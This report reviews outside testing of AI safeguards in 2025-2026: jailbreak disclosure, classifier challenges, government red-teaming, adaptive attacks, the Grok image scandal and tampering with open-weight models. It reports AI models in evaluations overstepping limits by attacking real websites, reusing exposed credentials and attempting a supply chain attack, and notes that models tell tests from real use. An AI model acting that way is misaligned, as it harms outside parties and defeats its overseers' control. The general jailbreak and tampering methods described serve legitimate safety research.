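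In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is one person's account of one report, and it doesn't show whether SpaceXAI read the email or fixed the flaw. But because SpaceXAI didn't reply, Barton-Cooper couldn't tell whether publishing the jailbreak would put people in danger. He and Gleave suspected that companies sometimes ignore reports because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them. They cited legal scholars who had warned of this incentive, but had no direct evidence that it explained SpaceXAI's silence, which could also have been due to an understaffed safety team.

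### The developers' case, and the comparison with software

Developers have good reason to want some secrecy, because anyone who reads about a working jailbreak for weapons advice can use it until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accepted this, but pointed out that coordinated disclosure in software traditionally limits the secrecy to a few months, during which researchers can still warn other affected companies privately. Software companies do not always follow this tradition. Non-disclosure agreements have spread through their bug bounty programs too, and Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first such program, has asked why anyone would sign an agreement like that "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

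A time limit also works less well for AI than for other software. A patch usually fixes a particular flaw for everyone who installs it, but OpenAI's first filter against the ChatGPT memorisation prompt missed a close variant. Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak could therefore help attackers even after the company has blocked it.

This is a reason to keep prompts and harmful answers confidential for longer than 90 days, but much less reason to permanently bar researchers from saying that a flaw existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a similar compromise. Agreements would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

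Developers also find it hard to verify good faith, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Software companies largely judge people by their conduct, such as whether they followed the rules and reported the flaw promptly. That should work for most AI flaws, because tests such as asking a chatbot for biased hiring advice harm nobody. It works badly for tests involving weapons, because a successful test gives the tester dangerous instructions that can't be taken back if the tester turns out to have lied. It makes sense to vet people before such tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

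Software law helps researchers less than they sometimes suggest. The American exemption for security research covers devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired and systems whose owner has given permission. An open-weight model on a researcher's own computer is like the acquired device. A closed model is more like someone else's website, and Perlmutter said she would have significant reservations about allowing unauthorised tests on other people's servers, partly because of the cost to their owners. The comparison with software law therefore gives researchers a good case for asking companies to grant permission in advance, as a safe harbor does, but a weak case for a right to test closed models without permission.

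Google objected that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI took a milder position. Its public safety bounty would consider a reward for a flaw outside its listed categories only if the flaw could directly harm users and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

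The ChatGPT case supports both sides, since OpenAI widened its filter within days but did not remove the memorised text from the model. Software companies can also patch some flaws quickly while others require a redesign, and they accept reports of both. Reports can help with long-term work too, if the developer keeps the examples and tests later models on them. Google's feedback buttons are poorly suited to this because users can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain the method that produced it, and Google does not acknowledge their reports.

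Developers could measure whether individual reports lead to lasting repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wanted an independent body to publish how many jailbreaks people reported for each model, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. Without figures like those the Zero Day Initiative provides for ordinary software, outsiders cannot check Google's view that case-by-case repair is the wrong approach, or the researchers' view that more reports would make models safer.

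## 2025 to 2026: outside testing of the safeguards on closed models

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly invited outsiders to attack the safeguards on their closed models, and published more measurements than developers had in most earlier cases. The testing focused on whether the models could be made to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Safeguards against biological misuse became much harder to get past on the best-defended models, but British government testers still found ways past the safeguards on every system they examined.

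### Anthropic's classifier challenges

Anthropic built two classifiers, one that checked users' requests and one that checked Claude's answers, to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote rules about what to allow (a recipe for mustard) and what to block (a recipe for mustard gas), then used Claude to generate many examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. It trained the classifiers on these examples, including translations and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks.

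Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two public challenges. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions in detail, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

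Anthropic then built a cheaper version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. At that rate, someone who tried twenty of those prompts at random would still get at least one past the classifiers about 59% of the time. Most earlier cases didn't compare the same model with and without the safeguard.

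In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

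The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. But a real attacker could take longer than a week.

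In May 2025 Anthropic moved its bounty participants to a new invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4, whose secrecy terms limited what they could publish. Further testing exposed two broad weaknesses, both of which involved disguising harmful material so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked only one side of the conversation.

Anthropic responded with a classifier that assessed the request and the answer together. It cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce this, Anthropic added a lighter first check on every conversation, using internal signals that Claude already produces as it writes. Only suspicious conversations go on to the check that needs more computing power. Because the first check doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can flag harmless conversations without annoying users.

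| Version | Human testing | Universal jailbreaks found | Effect on harmless requests | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | none | too many refusals | too high for practical use |
| February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | one, plus one borderline | refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% |
| January 2026 | over 1,700 hours | none | 0.05% refused | about 1% |

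The redesign clearly made the safeguard cheaper to run and less of a nuisance, which matters for safety because a company is more likely to keep such a safeguard switched on. The evidence that it stops more universal jailbreaks is weaker than it looks in the table. Even at the February 2025 rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The rounds also differed in their testers, models and questions. Successful attacks fell by more than half, which is better evidence, though Anthropic measured this itself.

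The new testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious flaw. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) also thank the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for attacking versions of the system. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but a month later AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

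A successful jailbreak does not always give an attacker a useful answer. Some jailbreaks that Anthropic studied lowered Claude's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it much less, and Anthropic worried that attackers would find new ones that left more of the model's ability intact.

### Reports from the American and British institutes

One of the clearest cases of an outside report leading to a repair came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

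CAISI at first thought other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws. Its team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. Most repairs to ordinary software take much longer, but they often have to reach customers' own machines, while OpenAI could change its own service. OpenAI did not give a success rate for the attack after the repair.

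The British institute AISI began a longer project with OpenAI in May 2025, on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some safeguards removed, internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them in response, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

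AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed product settings that had let harmful material in or out unchecked, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers. It also used a collection of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the improvement, which is more useful than blocking one prompt at a time.

By the end of the project, AISI thought OpenAI had substantially strengthened the safeguards. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so an ordinary attacker doing the same would probably have been banned before finishing. AISI's opinion carries weight because it had seen the system before and after the changes, but it depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI published the account of the project.

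Anthropic also let both institutes test its systems at several stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institutes' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. The arrangement was voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to AISI, which therefore could not report flaws before the launch.

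### How long experts need

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that leaves a model's answers nearly as good as they would be without safeguards. This is the closest thing to an outside measurement repeated across models.

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, released 2024 or 2025 | biological | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later | biological | over 7 hours |
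| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | cyberattacks | often "within hours" |

The first two figures, from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, show a fortyfold increase. AISI did not name the models, and they may come from different companies, so the increase is not necessarily an improvement in one product. The first model was quick to break because a jailbreak that was already public worked on it, while the experts had to invent one for the second. But AISI's testers had probably become more skilled in the meantime, which would make the real improvement larger.

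Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, called the time needed to break a model's safeguards a "pretty rough metric". In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said this time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours among recent models from different companies. One model took about five hours to break for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. A chatbot may therefore produce abuse even if it withstood weeks of testing on biological weapons.

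The two newest figures concern cyberattacks, so they can't show whether biological safeguards have kept improving. AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not check the final version because OpenAI had set it up incorrectly.

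In July 2026 AISI ran several rounds of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable on public hacking tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported by the launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before release.

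All these testers had help that an attacker would lack, including immediate feedback from OpenAI's classifiers, so an outsider starting from scratch would probably need longer than the times in the table. Those times are most useful for comparing models, provided AISI had similar access each time.

In its own testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After further repairs, it succeeded on none, though these figures cover only that one jailbreak.

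That is a good result for one jailbreak, but AISI's new attacks kept working, and they are a better guide to the remaining weaknesses. Other testers had similar success with other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

### Outside reports, company spending or better models

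More capable models may be slightly better at recognising attempts to misuse them, but that can't explain the fortyfold increase in six months. UK AISI looked for this effect in data from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

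GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5, but the model on its own gave a safe response to slightly fewer of the most severe biological requests in OpenAI's tests, 94.3% compared with 95.8%. It was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring around the model for the rest of the protection.

OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training methods, but Astra was also a more capable model, and nobody outside the company has separated the two effects.

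AISI and Davies both attribute most of the gains to the effort companies put into building and testing defences. This is probably right, and it explains why safeguards are strongest against biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their spending. But company spending and outside testing overlap, because developers pay for some of the testing, assign engineers to work with the institutes, and use the jailbreaks outsiders find to train and check their defences. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds, so an old report can still expose a weakness in a new model.

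It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without outsiders. There is no comparison group like Amazon and Kairos in the face-analysis audits, because the companies that invest most in safeguards also tend to invite the most testing. From the record, we can conclude only that companies decided to build the extra layers of defence, and that outsiders found particular gaps in them, which the companies then closed. OpenAI might have found some of those gaps itself, given the scale of its own testing.

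A company can also make a model harder to misuse by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they got in the way of legitimate users. This could be a sensible trade, but a fall in successful attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless requests the same safeguards refuse. Anthropic's figures are more informative because they include both.

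None of these figures measures actual misuse. Hours of expert effort measure how difficult an attack is, and a determined group may be willing to put in that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was teaching its members to use jailbreaks. Better safeguards may have stopped other groups, but attackers who give up leave little evidence.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

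In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, whose earlier work had exposed memorised text in ChatGPT, tested whether published defences worked as well as their developers believed. *The Attacker Moves Second* covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in material that a model reads. The team included researchers from three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

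Most of the defences had stopped almost every attack in the tests their inventors originally reported. Those tests often used fixed collections of known attacks, or attacks that adapted little to the defence. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated searches and human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks are misleading because the person who designs a defence usually knows those attacks and can train the defence to recognise them. Real attackers choose their methods after the defence is in place. An attack success rate close to zero may therefore mean only that the attacks in the test are out of date.

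Most of the 12 defences were research proposals, and the study did not test the full set of safeguards around a product such as Claude. Companies can also watch for repeated attempts and close accounts, while researchers may have unlimited attempts. The high failure rates therefore give reason to doubt the earlier tests of these defences, but they don't show that every commercial safeguard would fail as often.

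*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found the same difference on a smaller scale in two commercial models. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of automated attack. A panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

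By this standard, the fall from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's automated test is weaker evidence than the public demonstration, in which people could adapt for a week. The same is true of OpenAI's reduction from 10% to zero against one jailbreak. AISI's repeated rounds are stronger evidence because its testers looked for new attacks each time. An even better test, which the developers could already arrange, would give testers of similar skill the same number of hours and the same access to the old and new safeguards on one model.

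### Grok and sexualised images

The most visible failure of a closed model in this period began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. These requests took no special skill. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* used a narrower definition and a slightly shorter period, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised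 images of women.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they measure, and both are very large. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group also did not see users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images were altered photographs of real people or how many of those people had consented.

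On 9 January 2026 X began letting only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's public replies. Five days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then users, victims and journalists had made the problem obvious, and several governments had threatened or begun action. Most of the outside counts came later, so they probably did not cause these first restrictions.

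Reuters then tested the new restrictions. Its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and often told it that the people shown did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The sample was small, but it showed that the restrictions had not solved the problem. Other changes, such as limiting public replies, may still have reduced how many images people made and saw.

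European lawmakers went further by banning "nudification" apps. The European Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, and lawmakers added the ban during 2026. The amended law took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The timing suggests that the scandal helped create support for the ban, though campaigners had complained about such apps for years. It is too early to measure the ban's effect.

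The episode also complicates the argument about open models, because keeping the weights private meant the company could stop the abuse but did not ensure that it would. Kapoor and colleagues had found in 2024 that open image generators clearly made this kind of abuse worse, partly because closed services could block it. Yet Grok, a closed service with weak safeguards and a huge audience, produced millions of sexualised images in days.

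### When tests reached real systems

Outside testing has downsides too. For some tests, the developer turns safeguards off to measure how dangerous a model could be if they failed. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real systems during several such tests.

Some of the tests took place at Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to evaluate their models. Irregular asked models to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network, and told them they had no internet access. But it had set up the environment incorrectly, so the models could reach the public internet.

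In one test, Irregular invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website's address. An OpenAI model attacked the website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and found login details that it used to operate the site. According to OpenAI (2026), the model exploited a basic weakness and did not need to break out of a secure environment. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. Its investigation, still in progress when OpenAI published its account, had found no effect beyond the website's own data.

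Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests at Irregular. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet in such tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, thought testers probably needed new practices even if they followed all the existing ones. His company also tests leading models, so he has an interest in how people judge the industry.

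AISI had a separate incident in the same month. It had given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI had not told them exactly how they could use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which they went beyond the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of these, and in one of them it reused a login credential that another company's model had left in public view.

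AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It said the agents' actions were directed at "real people and organisations". In October AISI published an account of changes to its test security and an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack.

These incidents give little reason to avoid testing safeguards through an ordinary account, because a tester who asks a chatbot forbidden questions does not need to switch off its defences or let it operate a computer. They give more reason for caution when testing agents' ability to hack. More realistic tests are also more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use, so tests in an artificial environment may not show how a model normally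 behaves. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This makes another accident less likely, but it also removes one of the conditions that AISI had used to make its tests resemble a real attack.

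## 2025 to 2026: whether safeguards can last in open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic could repair the safeguards on their closed models while people were using them. The developer of an open-weight model has to get the safeguards right before release, because it can't change copies that people have downloaded.

### Why developers cannot recall weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run the model without contacting the developer, who can't install a filter, see what they ask or close their accounts. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published safety classifiers to go with their open models, but each user decides whether to run them. People also fine-tune the weights and upload the results under new names, often without the original licence's restrictions on use.

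*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testing then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was soon being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If outsiders had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the faulty copies would have stayed in use.

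A developer can still use an outside finding in its next release, companies that run the model as a service can add filters, and Hugging Face can take down altered copies. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that even well-meaning companies have to choose to install an update. Staff at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the paper.

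The safeguards in a downloaded model also stay as they were at release, while attackers' methods keep improving. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make removing them so slow or expensive that most people who would misuse the model give up.

### Tampering with 21 models

The fine-tuning studies of 2023 showed that removing safeguards was cheap, but they used different requests and scoring, so it was hard to tell whether newer models or defences were better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of alteration. The University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI led the work, and the Center for AI Safety supplied computing power. None of the researchers listed a post at Meta, Alibaba or Mistral, whose models they tested.

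Seven of the alterations were deliberate attacks. The other two involved fine-tuning on harmless data, to test whether customers might weaken a model's safeguards by accident. For each combination of model and alteration, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one, as a patient attacker would. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied.

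They also rejected any setting that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. Without this rule, the results would have exaggerated the danger, because a clumsy attack can ruin a model. When the team ignored the rule, one of Alibaba's models no longer refused much, but its score on the test fell from 59% to 18%, so it probably wouldn't have been much use to a criminal.

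Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Each model's worst score was above 0.74, and the worst scores for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models had little protection to begin with; Mistral's chat model, for example, scored 0.64 before anyone altered it.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models, which makes them sound closer to the leading models than they were. None had more than about 8 billion parameters, and five were research versions of a single Llama model with extra defences. The team also ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models. Under the same attack, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the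 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

So there is no sign that size itself protects a model, though the largest open models are harder to alter because fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and expertise. This is a bigger obstacle for individuals than for companies or governments, and any group that succeeds can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. The 2023 studies of OpenAI's fine-tuning service support that possibility.

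### Comparing failure rates

Even without tampering, safeguards also seem to be weaker in open models on average. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medicine. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

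The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open ones. Closed models did not get their lower rate by refusing everything. The 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless versions of the same instructions, and those that refused more of these were not noticeably safer. There were exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which refused about a third.

The 49-point gap does not measure the effect of publishing weights, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Newer models did better in both groups, and 17 of the 46 open models were Llama 3 models from 2024 or medical adaptations of them. All 17 had violation rates above 60%. Some open models were also very small, with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Among open models, size and release date each predicted the violation rate, and model family made almost no difference once Nakao and Takemoto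 controlled for both.

The comparison between open and closed models could not be adjusted for size in the same way, because closed developers rarely say how large their models are. Closed models also did better than open ones released at about the same time, so age alone does not explain the gap. But the oldest closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, violated the principles in 93.3% of cases, which shows that keeping weights private does not by itself prevent violations.

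Developers' effort probably explains part of the difference. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading closed models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold, and access to weights can't explain that variation because all four companies keep their weights private. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break.

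Some large open models also do well on standard safety tests. Ubicloud, a cloud company, reported that two open-weight models, Kimi and Nemotron, scored within 1.4 points of Claude on well-known safety benchmarks. It cautioned that developers have optimised heavily for these public tests, so the scores may overstate every model's safety. Ubicloud's report is a company blog post and weaker evidence than the other studies, but it suggests that the size of the gap between open and closed models depends a lot on the choice of models and tests.

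The robot study is most relevant to a hospital that plans to use a model without modifying it. It used plain instructions, without jailbreaks or fine-tuning, so it measured how often models refuse by default, not how hard it is to remove those refusals. Even if an open model matched Claude on this test, fine-tuning could still remove its safeguards.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR, trains the model to withstand simulated attacks. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had published, including one that used TAR and one with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking.

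| Version of Llama 3 8B | Worst harmfulness score after tampering | Average after harmless fine-tuning | Knowledge test before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | 0.35 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.26 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | not given | about 18% |

TAR gave some protection, but it lowered the model's score on the knowledge test to 18%, a loss few developers would accept. Random guessing would score roughly 10%, so the model had lost most of the ability the test measures. About 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. CRL didn't lower the test score and helped a little against accidental damage, but it gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

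The team then applied seven defences to three models, in case the published versions were poor examples. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did much better against a weak attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps (adjustments of the weights, each based on a small batch of examples). With careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few bad examples. Under a full-strength attack, models with Booster or a version of TAR scored 0.82 or higher.

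Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best fail within several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with defences against jailbreaks.

Part of the explanation may be that these methods hide a model's knowledge without removing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid "unlearning", a family of methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If a few examples on another subject can bring the knowledge back, it was probably still in the model after unlearning.

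### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that a model can't recover knowledge it never had. They trained models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The researchers worked at the UK's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They tested their own models rather than a company's product because the experiment required control over all the training data.

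The team began with 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and used another model to extract key terms from them. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main collection, including a lot of harmless biology. For the last phase of training, a milder filter sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. It removed about 5% of the documents in that phase, compared with about 9% under the stronger filter. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, which had 6.9 billion parameters.

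To measure the result, the team used multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is not dangerous in itself. Models can score well on such tests without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing among four answers should score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder format, where a model had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

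The filtered models also resisted tampering when the team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. Circuit breaking, by comparison, soon stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

Filtered models could still use information they were given, and did well when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, and a model with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But every combination failed when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

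It is unclear how much this weakness matters. As O'Brien and colleagues note, someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. But a model might help a novice understand and combine papers. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has directly tested how well a large model with a search tool can do this in a field it has no knowledge of.

Running ten thousand steps is also fairly inexpensive. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. Finding suitable training text may be harder than paying for the computing, but the experiment did not test this because the researchers already had a collection.

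The experiment also covered only one subject, in fairly small models. It measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields. According to Casper and colleagues, it has been less effective at providing lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It may also work poorly against cyberattacks, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

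### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards and tested how dangerous it would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. All five researchers worked at OpenAI. They imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained copies of the model to stop refusing, then tried to make them as good as possible at biology or hacking. They did not release these copies.

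OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests. The first is whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second concerns marginal risk, or whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

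| Test | Result for the worsened copy |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests at OpenAI | one point better than o3 on one test, worse on the other three |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio | about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking competitions | below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | no successes without hints, for this or any other model tested |

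OpenAI had already judged that its closed model o3 was below the High level. SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks. METR also gave feedback on the work. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the worsened copies did not reach High, and the researchers say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not try to make its rivals' models more dangerous in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. But a real attacker might find better training data or tools than OpenAI did, or restore biology text OpenAI had filtered out. The results also dated quickly, as two of the open models used for comparison came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

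The company was judging its own product at a time when it wanted to release it. SecureBio's involvement makes the biology results more credible, and outsiders can now repeat the whole evaluation because they have the weights. In most of the closed-model tests in 2025 and 2026, outsiders could do only what the developer allowed.

Since developers can't recall weights, testing a worsened copy is the most sensible thing to do, but it doesn't make the model safer. OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss would do limited extra harm without its safeguards. A more capable model might fail the same tests, and its developer would then need lasting safeguards or have to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

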